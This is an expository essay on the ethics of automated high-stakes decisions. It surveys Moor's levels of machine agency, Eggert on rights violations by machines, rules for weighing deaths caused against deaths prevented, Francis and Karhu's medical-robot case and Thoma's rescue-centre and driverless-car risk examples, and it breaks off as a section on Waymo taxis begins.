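# Moral risks of automated decisions in high-stakes domains: weighing wrongs against benefits

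## What an artificial moral agent is and what it means for one to do wrong

Courts, hospitals, welfare agencies, transport companies and armies now use machines to help decide what happens to people. Sometimes an official still studies each case. A decision is automated when the machine makes it, or largely settles it without anyone judging the person's case afresh. Such systems can save lives and money, but they can also kill, jail or impoverish people who did nothing to cause it. Philosophers, engineers and lawmakers disagree about how to weigh these harms against the benefits.

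Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, and a company offers to replace them with driverless cars that will kill 50. A better airbag that halved the deaths would raise few objections, because everyone who still died would have died without it. But of the cars' 50 victims, perhaps only 30 would have died anyway, while a human driver would have seen and avoided the other 20. The cars would then save 70 people and kill 20 who would otherwise have been safe. The families of those 20 could truthfully tell the city council that their relatives would be alive if it had turned the company down, and it is not obvious that citing the 70 lives saved answers them.

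### Harms, wrongs and the human baseline

Harming someone means making them worse off, while wronging them means violating what they are owed. Either can happen without the other. A baker who opens a better shop across the street from an older one harms the old baker without wronging them. An official who throws away an application unread wrongs the applicant, even if the application would have failed anyway.

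Philosophers who write about rights also distinguish violating a right from infringing it. Violating a right means acting against it without sufficient justification. Infringing it means acting against it with sufficient justification, typically because the alternative was much worse. For example, a hiker may break into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard, but still owes the owner for the door. People can also forfeit a right, as an unjust attacker does, and then nobody wrongs them by using the force that self-defence requires. The 20 pedestrians forfeited nothing, so whether the switch to driverless cars violates their rights or only infringes them depends on whether saving the other 70 is sufficient justification. Pointing out that the 20 had rights does not settle this. Even if the switch is justified, someone probably still owes the families something.

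Moral risk is the prospect that deploying a system will wrong people, judged by the likelihood, number and gravity of those wrongs. People already drive, set bail and choose targets, often badly, so it makes little sense to judge a system's moral risk without comparing it to the human baseline. This baseline is the record of the people or procedures the system would replace or assist.

A machine that performs only as well as people do may not be good enough. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018), a survey of research on building machines capable of ethical reasoning, gives two reasons for holding machines to a higher standard than people. First, a small fault in one driver is confined to that driver, but the same fault in software that a large manufacturer installs around the world can add up to something very serious. Second, societies have learned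 to predict and manage human mistakes, but machines can fail where a person would not, so a machine with a good average record can still make errors that nobody has prepared for. Cave and colleagues do not say what level of performance would be acceptable, and they expect it to vary with context.

### Moor's four levels

How far a machine can do wrong, rather than just cause harm, depends on what kind of machine it is. The philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four levels in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), and his list is still the usual starting point.

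An ethical impact agent is any machine whose operation has good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's examples include a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time, and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. A cash machine pays out the right amount and an aircraft alarm sounds near the ground, though neither device represents honesty or the value of life. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor describes such machines as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, free will and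 intentionality (mental states that are about something).

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reserve the term "artificial moral agent" for the top two levels, meaning machines that make morally significant choices using some representation of moral considerations, without real-time human direction. Formosa and Ryan mostly set level 4 aside, because nobody has settled whether a machine could be conscious, and divide level 3 by breadth. A level 3a machine handles moral problems in one domain, meaning an area of use with its own purpose, affected people and rules. One example is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's Ethical Governor, which checks an autonomous weapon's actions against the rules of war. It could not help a family doctor weigh a patient's privacy against a duty of care, the sort of question Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's MedEthEx program was meant for. A level 3b machine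 is general-purpose and could cope with moral situations that nobody designed it for. The most capable level 3b machines would do whatever a full ethical agent does, with or without consciousness.

A bail score, which estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss court or commit a new offence before trial, ranks low on this scale. Cave and colleagues imagine a comparable machine that watches patients through a camera, infers their blood sugar and offers insulin whenever the level reaches a set point. Inferring blood sugar from video is hard, but applying the rule is trivial, so the machine does almost no ethical reasoning even though its output matters a great deal to the patient. Similarly, the hard part of a bail score is estimating the risk. People decide how much risk justifies jailing someone, either when they choose the cut-off or when a judge reads the score. The score is therefore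 an ethical impact agent, or an implicit ethical agent if its designers built in some safeguard. Yet if judges simply follow it, the decision to jail someone is automated, even though the score falls well short of artificial moral agency.

Driverless cars are one level up. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, classes them, along with most current AI, as implicit ethical agents, because their engineers hard-code good behaviour as safety constraints. Formosa and Ryan describe a car that would reach level 3a. When a crash is unavoidable, it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group, on the ground that this maximises happiness and that maximising happiness is right. They call this judgement simplistic and think someone could probably build a basic version of the car already. An ordinary driverless car might steer the same way in a given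 crash, but its engineers did not give it a value to apply.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and many software agents, fit the scale less neatly. They are general-purpose models, used in many domains but not built for any one. Formosa and Ryan thought level 3b distant, partly because it seemed to require common sense and an understanding of natural language. Today's models handle language fluently and can identify the competing moral considerations in medical, legal or military cases that are new to them. That evidence places them at level 3, nearer to 3b than to 3a. Czyszczoń would disagree, holding that explicit ethical agents largely remain a research programme because nobody has formalised ethics consistently enough for a machine to use. But that difficulty mostly affects machines that calculate from written principles, and Formosa and Ryan allow that a neural network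 trained on ethical examples might qualify. A more serious doubt is whether the moral reasons a model writes out are the ones that produced its answer. Cave and colleagues want a machine's explanations to reflect its actual processing at least to some degree, since otherwise they are stories made up after the fact. How far language models meet that condition is unsettled. Whether a model is working as an artificial moral agent also depends on its job. A model that only advises a person, who then decides, is not working as one, whatever it could do in another role.

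### Who does the wrong?

None of these machines has duties in the ordinary sense, which creates a puzzle that the philosopher Linda Eggert calls "agency without duties". My right that you not run me over corresponds to your duty not to do so, and you violate the right by breaching the duty. Only agents with certain powers of understanding and control have duties, which is why we don't say that a toddler or a tiger violates rights. A driverless car lacks those powers. So if it kills a pedestrian and no human has breached a duty, it seems to follow that nobody violated the pedestrian's right to life, and that the pedestrian was terribly harmed but not wronged.

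Some harms caused by machines can be explained by a human's breach of duty, such as a company skimping on testing or an officer switching on a weapon in a crowded street. Eggert accepts this explanation for the straightforward cases, but she is interested in those where the machine acted so independently that nobody can trace the harm to a human failing. (The related problem of whom to hold responsible afterwards is called the responsibility gap.) She tests three ways of describing what happens to the victim and finds none satisfactory.

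Eggert objects to the view that a pedestrian killed by a driverless car is simply unlucky, like a hiker killed by lightning, and that nobody acted wrongly. People who have done nothing to lose their right not to be harmed normally have claims when someone harms them, including claims to compensation, and she argues that replacing the driver with software should not remove those claims. She grants that the car is not like a reckless driver either. It falls somewhere between the driver and a runaway trolley set rolling by the wind. Her objection relies on the conviction that the victims' rights have been transgressed, which is the very point in dispute. It counts in her favour, though, that people deploy driverless cars and profit from them, which is not true of lightning.

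Another answer is to drop the assumption that only an agent with duties can violate a right. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a view of this kind in *The Realm of Rights*. It is attractive here because it would allow the pedestrian's family to say that the car violated a right, which would support their claim to compensation. The standard criticism, which Eggert takes from Jeff McMahan, is that moral constraints do not apply to boulders or tigers, however deadly, and something that is not subject to a constraint cannot break it. Eggert thinks that rescuing the view for machines would require inventing a new kind of moral agent, one that can violate duties but cannot fulfil them in any meaningful way. It is hard to see any justification for doing so other than the wish to have someone to blame.

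The remaining possibility is to build machines that behave as if they had duties. Eggert calls this the moral room, after John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following a rulebook. The occupant of a moral room would look up moral problems and hand out correct answers. An autonomous weapon, for example, might treat civilians exactly as it would if it knew they had a right to life. Eggert argues that this is still not complying with a duty, because complying means doing what morality requires for the right reasons and while aware of the alternatives. That takes what she calls moral receptiveness, which means perceiving the moral features of a situation, reasoning about how they interact, wanting to get the decision right, and having scruples about getting it wrong. How much its absence matters depends, she says, on the case.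 It may be decisive for criminal sentencing but is irrelevant to sorting recycling.

Moor would not be persuaded by Eggert's objection. A chess program plays excellent chess without any awareness of what it is doing, and he sees no reason why ethics should be different, so long as the machine gets the right information and processes it acceptably. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because chess has a winner and there is usually no agreed way to score a moral dilemma. Even so, it matters more to a pedestrian that the car stops than that it has scruples. Eggert's objection shows that a machine in a moral room does not fulfil duties, but not that it treats people worse than a human would, so engineers can still aim to build a moral room. However, the moral room does not explain who wrongs the victim when the rulebook fails.

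Eggert also considers whether delegating a wrongful act to a robot could make it permissible. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but not to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Suppose pushing him is wrong partly because the pusher intends to use him as a tool. A robot may have no such intention, so having it push the man might seem permissible. Few would accept that people can avoid wrongdoing this way. Eggert suggests basing rules such as "never kill civilians" on victims' rights, which hold regardless of who or what does the killing.

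Even if no human breaches a duty at the moment of the crash, humans chose to put the car on the road knowing roughly how many people it would kill. They have duties, and the people at risk can ask them to justify that choice. Eggert reaches much the same conclusion, that whether to delegate such decisions is a question about what responsible agents owe one another. One can therefore assess the moral risk of deploying a system without first deciding whether the system itself can do wrong.

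### Whether to build such machines at all

Some of these problems would disappear if nobody built artificial moral agents, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, see no good reason to build them. They reject six reasons that researchers had offered: that such machines are inevitable, would prevent harm, would earn public trust, would refuse immoral uses, would reason better than people, and would improve our understanding of morality. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics, but would still let academics study them.

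Much of their case rests on a distinction between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is surrounded by vulnerable people, but its trainers make it safe and reliable, and nobody demands that it reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works where lives are at stake, but the human operator decides what to do. They argue that preventing harm requires safety, not moral agency. Lifts have door sensors, lawn mowers have guards, and people do not use chainsaws in daycare centres. They also argue that calling machines better moral reasoners than humans requires a standard of moral truth to measure them by, and that people who hand over their moral decisions may lose the skill of making them.

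In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight machine ethicists address the six reasons in turn and often disagree with one another. Adam Poulsen gives up inevitability as a reason but expects the shortage of caregivers to make moral machines necessary in healthcare, within limits. He thinks a care robot should adapt to a patient's values but a surgical robot should not, because a moral decision during an operation could injure the patient. The Andersons would keep humans in the loop where the ethics is in dispute. Alan Winfield studies ethical machines as a scientific question and doubts that it is wise to use them in the real world. Fabio Fossa has perhaps the best answer to the distinction between situations and roles. He argues that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, then handing the whole task to an autonomous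 machine also hands over the moral role, whether or not anyone meant to.

Formosa and Ryan make the fullest, though qualified, case for artificial moral agents. They agree that a toaster needs only to be safe. But they argue that safety is not enough when doing nothing would allow harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, or when safety conflicts with some other value, as when a patient refuses medicine. If asking a human is also impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate, the machine needs to make a moral judgement. Examples are a robotic triage nurse with too few drugs and a car a fraction of a second before a crash.

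The crash example proves less than they want. A car has to do something in the last half-second, but it could follow a fixed rule (brake hard, stay in the lane), and a car that does so remains an implicit ethical agent. Cave and colleagues suggest a better dividing line. They think a machine needs ethical reasoning where experts cannot state a fully specific rule in advance and there are too many morally different situations to list. It is debatable whether driving meets those conditions, but running the treatment decisions of a whole hospital surely does. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's argument is strong wherever a fixed rule or a human standing by can handle the decision, and much weaker elsewhere. Formosa and Ryan conclude that one should judge such machines by context and purpose instead of accepting or rejecting them all. Moor had already added that competence is only half of the assessment,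 since a robot might be perfectly competent to choose someone's next meal and the person could still justifiably prefer to choose it.

Cave and colleagues think there are good initial reasons to build machines that reason about ethics, but they also see risks. Such a machine may fail or be corrupted through false information, bad training examples or a hacker, and if it argues well, it could persuade people to accept its mistakes. It may also impose one set of values. Some moral conflicts may have no single right answer, and whatever rule of thumb the programmers choose for them could spread across the world with the product, a danger they call value imperialism. Engineers might also create moral patients, beings whose own interests count, which people could no longer treat as tools or switch off at will.

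The last risk is that automation will weaken human judgement. It hides people's incompetence, erodes their skills, and tends to fail in the unusual cases where people need those skills. Cave and colleagues cite Air France Flight 447, which crashed after its pilots responded poorly to a stall, and they see no reason why moral skill would be different. In the extreme case, people would no longer know what it means for a machine to get a moral decision wrong.

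Apart from the creation of moral patients, none of these dangers requires an artificial moral agent. A bail score or benefits formula that represents no moral considerations can still fail at scale, impose one contestable standard on everyone and leave officials out of practice at judging cases. A moratorium like the one van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose would not cover such a system.

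## Two thought experiments about weighing: a medical robot and a rescue centre

Anyone who deploys a machine that can kill needs a way to weigh the people it will kill against the people it will save. Suppose human error in some activity kills 100 people a year. A machine could take over the work and prevent 95 of those deaths, but its own mistakes would kill 15 people whom humans would not have harmed. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 20. Philosophers have several rules for judging such a trade-off, and these rules differ on whether it is permissible to use the machine.

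### Rules for weighing

The simplest rule is to add up the outcomes. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, would count 80 fewer deaths and deploy the machine. When they can't be sure of the results, they usually compare the options by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death minus 100, drug A has an expected utility of 90 and the other two have zero. Jill should prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the others would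 do more good, because what she ought to do depends on what she knows when she has to choose. This matters for machines because their programmers know less than a person on the spot would.

Deontologists think there are constraints on how people may treat one another, even in pursuit of good ends. The usual examples in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2011) are lying, torture and killing the innocent. Some deontologists hold that constraints are absolute. If an absolute constraint covers the machine's 15 killings, nobody may deploy it to prevent 95 deaths, or any larger number. But the constraint may not cover them. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally ruled out ever killing an innocent person intentionally, and a machine's errors are not intentional killings.

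Constraints prohibit harming innocent people even to prevent greater harms of the same type. It is hard to see how it could be wrong to minimise what one objects to, a problem that Bruns (2021) examines in a thesis on the "paradox of deontology". A partial answer is that duties not to harm are more demanding than duties to aid. *Duty and Doubt*, an essay on how deontologists should choose when they are unsure of the facts, starts from this premise. If it is right, the people deploying the machine have a stronger duty not to cause 15 deaths than to prevent any 15 of the 95.

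To express how much stronger, let a death the machine causes count *w* times as much as a death it prevents. The benefits of deployment then outweigh the harms if 95 is greater than 15*w*, or *w* is below about 6.3. A consequentialist, who sets *w* at 1, would easily approve the machine, while someone who thinks killing a person is ten times as bad as failing to save one would refuse. The driverless cars imagined earlier, which saved 70 people and killed 20 others, have a break-even point of only 3.5, so a council that set *w* at 5 would accept the machine and turn down the cars.

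The threshold view is a compromise on which a constraint holds until enough good is at stake, typically the avoidance of a catastrophe. The weight *w* is a ratio, whereas this threshold could be a total amount of good. If ten cities adopt the machine, it prevents 950 deaths and causes 150, so the total good is ten times larger than in one city but the ratio is the same. A threshold set by the total could therefore forbid the machine in one city and permit it in ten, and the number of cities seems an odd reason to approve of it. Someone who holds the threshold view at least has to specify whether the threshold is a ratio or a total.

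These rules all compare totals, whereas ex ante justification compares each person's prospects before anyone knows who will gain or lose. If the 100 deaths fall at random on a population of a million, the machine cuts each person's yearly risk from 100 in a million to 20 in a million, so everyone has a selfish reason to accept it. But suppose that the machine's mistakes all involve wheelchair users, who number 50,000. Human error used to kill about five of them a year, and the machine kills 15, so their risk roughly triples. The totals and *w* are unchanged, yet a wheelchair user would be right to reject the machine. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) defends a principle of fairness in the distribution of risk for this sort of reason, alongside the aim of reducing deaths and injuries overall. Crash data would be needed to determine whether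 real driverless cars spread their risks evenly.

People might also be unsure which of these moral views is right. Some philosophers would treat this like any other uncertainty and weight each view by how confident they are in it. Suppose a council is 80% confident that *w* is 1 and 20% confident that it is 20. The weighted average is 4.8, so the council deploys the machine. If *w* is 50 on the stricter view, the average rises to 10.8 and the council refuses, although it still thinks that view is probably wrong. If the stricter view is absolute and *w* is infinite, any confidence in that view is enough for the council to refuse.

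The philosopher Alexander Pruss shows that the problem arises even without infinite values. In an example from *another thought on consequentializing* (Pruss 2022), breaking some constraint would be wrong even to save a million lives, so breaking it must count as worse than a million deaths. If an act would save ten thousand lives but has a 1% chance of breaking such a constraint, the expected wrong is worse than ten thousand deaths. The calculation therefore forbids the act, and the ten thousand die. Pruss finds this very implausible. It is a problem for anyone who wants to treat constraints as very large numbers and then calculate as usual, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this kind of swamping by remote moral possibilities among the field's open problems.

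### The medical robot

When the machine is switched on, nobody knows who its 15 victims will be. Philosophers call such victims statistical, because the decision-maker knows roughly how many there will be but not who. A victim is identified if the decision-maker knows which person will suffer. Most people find it harder to sacrifice an identified person, and it is not obvious whether that is a moral insight or a weakness of imagination. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argue that the distinction between statistical and identified victims can make a moral difference to how people should program machines.

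Francis and Karhu reject what they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which holds that people may program a machine to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to do it in the same situation. If the thesis were true, anyone programming a car for a collision could simply work out what a person in control of it ought to do. They think this misdescribes programming. An engineer who programs a car to brake for pedestrians gives the car a disposition, which it may act on many times or never, and does not perform the act of braking.

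Sometimes the disposition does good by being widely known. Francis and Karhu imagine police robots that respond to any hostage-taking with immediate lethal force, killing kidnappers and hostages alike. Ordering this during an actual siege would be wrong. But if every would-be kidnapper knew about the robots, there would probably be no kidnappings, so it might be permissible to program them that way. Francis and Karhu make the same point about a doomsday device that deters nuclear war, provided that rival states are certain to behave rationally and nothing can go wrong. These cases refute the thesis if one accepts their assumptions, but they have little bearing on a hospital or a road, where no one is trying to deter the victims.

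The medical robot thought experiment does not rely on deterrence. Ali, Bianca and Annabelle are unconscious with a rare disease, and their blood types are A, B and AB. The disease will soon progress to the same stage in all three patients, and stages A, B and AB are equally likely. Each stage is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. The robot can give a drug to all three patients or to none, and the drug reverses who lives and who dies. If the disease reaches stage A, for instance, Ali will live and the two women will die without the drug, but with it Ali will die and the women will recover.

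In the first case, a doctor controls the robot and can see that the disease has reached the A stage. Giving the drug would mean knowingly killing Ali, who would otherwise be fine, to save two others. Most people balk at that, including many who would divert a runaway train from five people towards one. In the second case, the disease has progressed, but the doctor cannot find out how far and has to decide at once. The drug would cut each patient's chance of dying from two-thirds to one-third. Here, giving the drug seems permissible. In the third case, the disease has not yet progressed, and the staff must program the robot irreversibly. The stage will be known by the time the robot acts, but the staff do not know it now, and programming the robot to give the drug again cuts each patient's risk from two-thirds to one-third. If they may do so, they may program the robot to do what the doctor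 in the first case may not do, and the Reduction to Acts Thesis is false.

Francis and Karhu state an obvious objection using a principle from the economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. If you know that you would rightly prefer one option to another however the facts turned out, you should prefer it now. The staff know that they would rightly refuse to kill Ali at the A stage, Bianca at the B stage, and Annabelle at the AB stage, and they are certain to reach one of those stages. According to the objection, then, not knowing the name does not give them permission to kill.

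Francis and Karhu reply that this Principle of Full Information clashes with other common beliefs. Many people think we should prevent a single death rather than any number of headaches. Yet delivering aspirin for minor pains puts more vehicles on the road, and in a large country the extra traffic is bound to kill someone. If we had full information about that person, we would stop the deliveries, so the principle implies that we should stop them, but few people think so. Francis and Karhu suggest that an identified death may outweigh any number of headaches while a statistical death does not, though they call this arguable.

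They also give a more direct argument, adapted from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose there are three drugs, each working like the original but on only one patient, and again nobody knows the stage. Ali's drug cuts his risk of dying from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else. It might kill him when he would otherwise have lived, but so might cancer surgery, and nobody would refuse him an operation with a one-third risk of death if he had a two-thirds chance of dying from the cancer. So a doctor may give Ali his drug. The same reasoning covers Bianca and Annabelle, whatever the doctor has already given the others. But giving all three drugs has exactly the same effect as giving the original one. The full-information principle does not rule out any single step, because Ali's drug saves him in some stages and kills him in others.

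A critic could accept each drug separately but reject giving all three, since only the combination makes it certain that the doctor will kill somebody. But it is hard to see who could complain about the combination, because the drugs do not interact and each patient's own drug halves their risk. The argument does not refute the principle outright, because a utilitarian can keep it by saying that the doctor should have killed Ali in the first place. Francis and Karhu acknowledge this. They cite work by the economist John Harsanyi showing that, given a few minor assumptions, only utilitarians can consistently accept both principles of this kind and the claim that one should do whatever is in everyone's interest ex ante. Anyone who thinks that killing Ali is wrong therefore has to give up either the principle or the claim about ex ante interests.

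Francis and Karhu need only the weak claim that being in everyone's interest gives a policy some justification. They do not claim that ex ante interests justify everything, which would be a mistake. One counterexample they mention comes from Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. A town fits its ambulances with a computerised braking system that will not stop for a pedestrian if a larger number of patients on board would die as a result. This seems wrong even if it raises everyone's chance of survival. In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) accept that reasoning from a contract everyone would sign leads to a rule of minimising harm, but they reject that reasoning because it ignores both the claims people have in a particular situation and the difference between negative and positive rights. They observe that the same logic would allow a machine to select healthy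 people and kill them for their organs whenever this saved several others.

The philosopher Johann Frick has proposed a test that would rule out both the organ machine and the medical robot. Under this test, if a procedure can be divided into stages, each carried out by a person or by a machine acting in a person's place, every stage must be justifiable to each person at the time it happens. In his example, an automatic process could pick ten of a hundred children with paraplegia by lottery, perform lethal experiments on them and use the results to cure the other 90. Frick thinks it would be wrong to start the process, but permissible to give all the children a pill that would kill about ten and cure the rest.

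Francis and Karhu answer with a variant in which a button kills ten children at random and doctors then learn the cure from their bodies, a use none of the children had objected to. Nobody ever chooses a known child to die for the others, so this version should pass Frick's test if pressing the button is in every child's interest, yet it seems just as wrong. They suggest that both versions are wrong because they involve killing children in order to use their bodies. This explanation is plausible, and it also distinguishes the organ machine from the medical robot, whose victim dies from a treatment that was a good bet for that patient.

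Suppose the staff program the robot, then learn that Ali is the one who will die, and can still stop it. It seems they should, but then programming it was pointless. Francis and Karhu prefer to respond by limiting their conclusion to machines that nobody can override later. They also suggest that a fair gamble might bind people afterwards. If ten people can share resources equally and get ten units each, or hold a lottery in which eight get twelve and two get five, the lottery offers each of them 10.6 on average. Once they have held it, it seems right to stick to the result, even though they could still divide the resources equally.

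A car half a second before a crash easily meets the condition that nobody can intervene, but a hospital or welfare office often does not, because its staff can see the names and have time to stop the process. Unless the lottery reply works, Francis and Karhu's argument is a much weaker defence for such places than for a car manufacturer.

### Small chances and large fleets

Uncertainty about who will suffer is different from uncertainty about whether the dangerous situation will arise at all. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves rely on the second kind in their chapter "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing". According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Robot Ethics 2.0*, which includes the chapter, they argue that robots are not really moral agents, so their ethics ought to be consequentialist. But people are moral agents and constraints still apply to them, so it does not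 follow that they may build such robots.

The constraint might nevertheless not apply to the builders if the odds are low enough. In the argument Francis and Karhu report, the reason to provide a benefit weakens in proportion to the benefit's probability, but the constraint against imposing a possible harm may weaken faster as the harm becomes less likely. It might be wrong to kill one person to cure any number of headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01% chance of death on someone for a 0.01% chance of curing a billion headaches. If so, engineers could program a robot to kill one person to relieve a billion headaches, provided the situation had only a 0.01% chance of ever arising.

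Suppose, for illustration, that when a killing is certain, the constraint against it counts for 1,000 and the good it would do counts for 100, so the killing is plainly wrong. Suppose also that the good shrinks in proportion to the probability of the killing, and the constraint in proportion to the square of the probability. At a 1% chance, the good counts for 1 and the constraint for 0.1. The good is now ten times the constraint, and this ratio grows as the chance gets smaller.

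Whether constraints behave like this is controversial. Francis and Karhu would find it surprising if reasons not to harm had a different structure from reasons to help. They also point out that Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach have built a decision theory for absolute constraints that satisfies the standard axioms, and those axioms rule out this kind of curve. Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, objects to multiplying a constraint by a probability at all. On this view, someone who cannot know that an act is in their power has different actions available, not a discounted version of the same action. Jill, for example, cannot choose to cure her patient and can only relieve the complaint or gamble with the patient's life.

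Even if the curve is right, it may not help a manufacturer. Talbot and colleagues suggested that engineers could often ignore constraints because a car will very rarely face a conflict between respecting rights and doing the most good. Francis and Karhu reply that this might be true of one car. If each car has a 0.01% chance of a collision that poses this conflict and the company sells 100,000 cars, the chance that none ever does is 0.9999 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.0045%. The company should expect about ten such collisions and can be practically certain of at least one, so it cannot treat the killing as a remote possibility.

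This reply is decisive if the constraint concerns the chance that the company will kill somebody, but weaker if it concerns what the company does to each individual. If ten people are killed in a country of ten million, each person's chance of being killed is still one in a million, however many cars are on the road. Talbot and colleagues could adopt that position, but it would be an ex ante justification, which would face the same problems with ambulances and organs and would fail for any group that faced most of the risk.

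### The rescue centre

A fleet can also change which choice is right when the machine kills nobody. In an example from *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022), an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Everything else is equal. The team would save 1.5 people on average at the second accident, so a machine that maximises the expected number of lives saved will always send it there.

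Many people would choose the certain rescue, and the philosopher Johanna Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. For anyone unconvinced, she lowers the chance of saving three people to 34%. The gamble then saves 1.02 lives on average, just above one, so the machine would still take it. Yet it is very hard to say what would be wrong with saving the one person for certain.

A preference for the safer option despite its lower average is called risk aversion. Economists can often explain it without assuming that people dislike risk itself. A person who takes £100 over a 50% chance of £300 may get less benefit from the extra £200 than from the first £100. This doesn't explain choosing the certain rescue, because the third person's life matters as much as the first person's. That choice reflects pure risk aversion, which the usual method of building artificial agents does not allow for.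 Engineers specify how good each outcome is and then design or train the system to maximise the average. Thoma thinks they have mostly adopted this neutral attitude to risk without noticing that it needs defending.

Now suppose that a regulator has to set one policy for a hundred such choices, and that the accidents are independent. Always choosing the certain rescue saves exactly 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and it saves more than 100 if at least 34 of the gambles succeed. The chance that it saves fewer people than the safe policy is below 0.5%. Insisting on the safe policy now looks unreasonable, because it almost guarantees that more people will die.

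The lower the gamble's chance of success, the more cases it takes to be confident that gambling will save more people than the safe policy. At 34%, there is still about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe policy after a hundred cases, and it would take over 30,000 cases to bring that chance below 0.5%. A regulator with a few hundred cases a year could reasonably gamble at 50% and still hesitate at 34%.

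In Thoma's other example, a self-driving car is approaching a pedestrian who is stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it will kill the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that will kill two people in another car. Changing lanes means 0.002 expected deaths instead of 0.003, but many drivers would stay put to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such encounters, staying put would kill about 300 people. Changing lanes would kill about 200, with only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. Thoma stipulates that nothing else of moral importance separates the options. In practice something might, since changing lanes endangers two people who were otherwise safe. Someone with a high *w* could object to that however many times the choice was repeated, because repetition settles how to treat risk but doesn't change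 *w*.

The moral proxy problem, as she calls it, is the question of whom a machine stands in for. It might act for a low-level agent, the person who would otherwise have made the choice, such as the car's owner. Or it might act for a high-level agent who controls many machines at once, such as a manufacturer or a regulator. If the car stands in for its owner, it should reflect attitudes to risk that a reasonable owner could have, including some risk aversion. If it stands in for the regulator, it should be risk neutral in each encounter, because that almost certainly saves more lives overall.

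Owners and regulators would sometimes agree if they understood how everyone's choices combine. If every owner picks a selfish crash setting, all of them may be worse off than if everyone had an altruistic one, so each owner has reason to accept a common rule. But in Thoma's cases, one machine's choice does not change the odds that any other machine faces. A risk-averse owner who accepts the regulator's rule therefore has a car that takes gambles the owner dislikes, and gets no benefit in return.

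Each answer has drawbacks. Thoma favours low-level agents partly on the grounds that companies and governments should not impose one view of risk when reasonable people disagree about it. Owners are also closer to the harm. They decide to use the machine, may witness the accident and have to live with the memory, and it seems unfair to hold them responsible for a gamble they would never have taken. But manufacturers are choosing for thousands of machines, and they would have to ignore the foreseeable death toll to act as if they were not. It would be unfair to blame them for that toll if they had programmed each car to suit its owner. This complicates the popular view that designers and users share responsibility, because each group can ask for the decision to be framed from its own position, and the machine can follow only one framing.

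Polling the public does not avoid the choice. Between 2016 and 2020 the Moral Machine website collected answers from people around the world to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. Thoma points out that these dilemmas described single crashes with certain outcomes, which presupposes the low-level view. The same people may prefer the certain rescue when asked about one case and the gambles when asked about a hundred. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue more generally, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, that someone has to decide who gets a say, how to elicit their judgements and how to combine them, and that these are moral decisions too.

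There are positions between full control by the user and full control by the regulator. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, consider the same choice for AI agents that act for people with little supervision. A "proxy agent" copies its user's attitude to risk, while an "off-the-shelf tool" has one chosen by its developers. Between these two options, developers could follow the user's attitude but rule out reckless settings, or offer a menu of tools with known track records, as pension providers offer cautious and aggressive funds. They could also set a different attitude for each domain, so that an agent handling money would be more cautious than one booking restaurants.

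Copying the user's attitude to risk makes most sense when the user bears the risk. Someone who prefers a guaranteed table at a dull restaurant to a 50% chance of one at a good restaurant is risking only their own dinner. Clatterbuck and colleagues themselves say that it would be unacceptable to match a car to a driver who likes to go 30 miles an hour over the limit. In both of Thoma's examples, the people who may die are strangers to the machine's owner, so there is no special reason to let the owner's attitude to risk decide what happens to them. That favours the regulator's view for cars, though less clearly for a nursing robot that looks after its own user. The frequency of the choice also matters. Thoma notes that low-level agents who face the same risky decision very often may have reason to be risk neutral as well. A dispatcher who sent out rescue teams every day therefore could not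 defend a policy of always taking the certain rescue by pointing out that each decision was reasonable on its own.

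## Driverless taxis: fewer injuries, different victims

Nearly 40,000 people die each year in crashes involving human drivers in the United States, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), so driving is an obvious place to look for lives that machines could save. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009 and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo publishes its crash record, so a real council can look up many of the numbers that the imaginary council choosing between 100 deaths and 50 had to guess.

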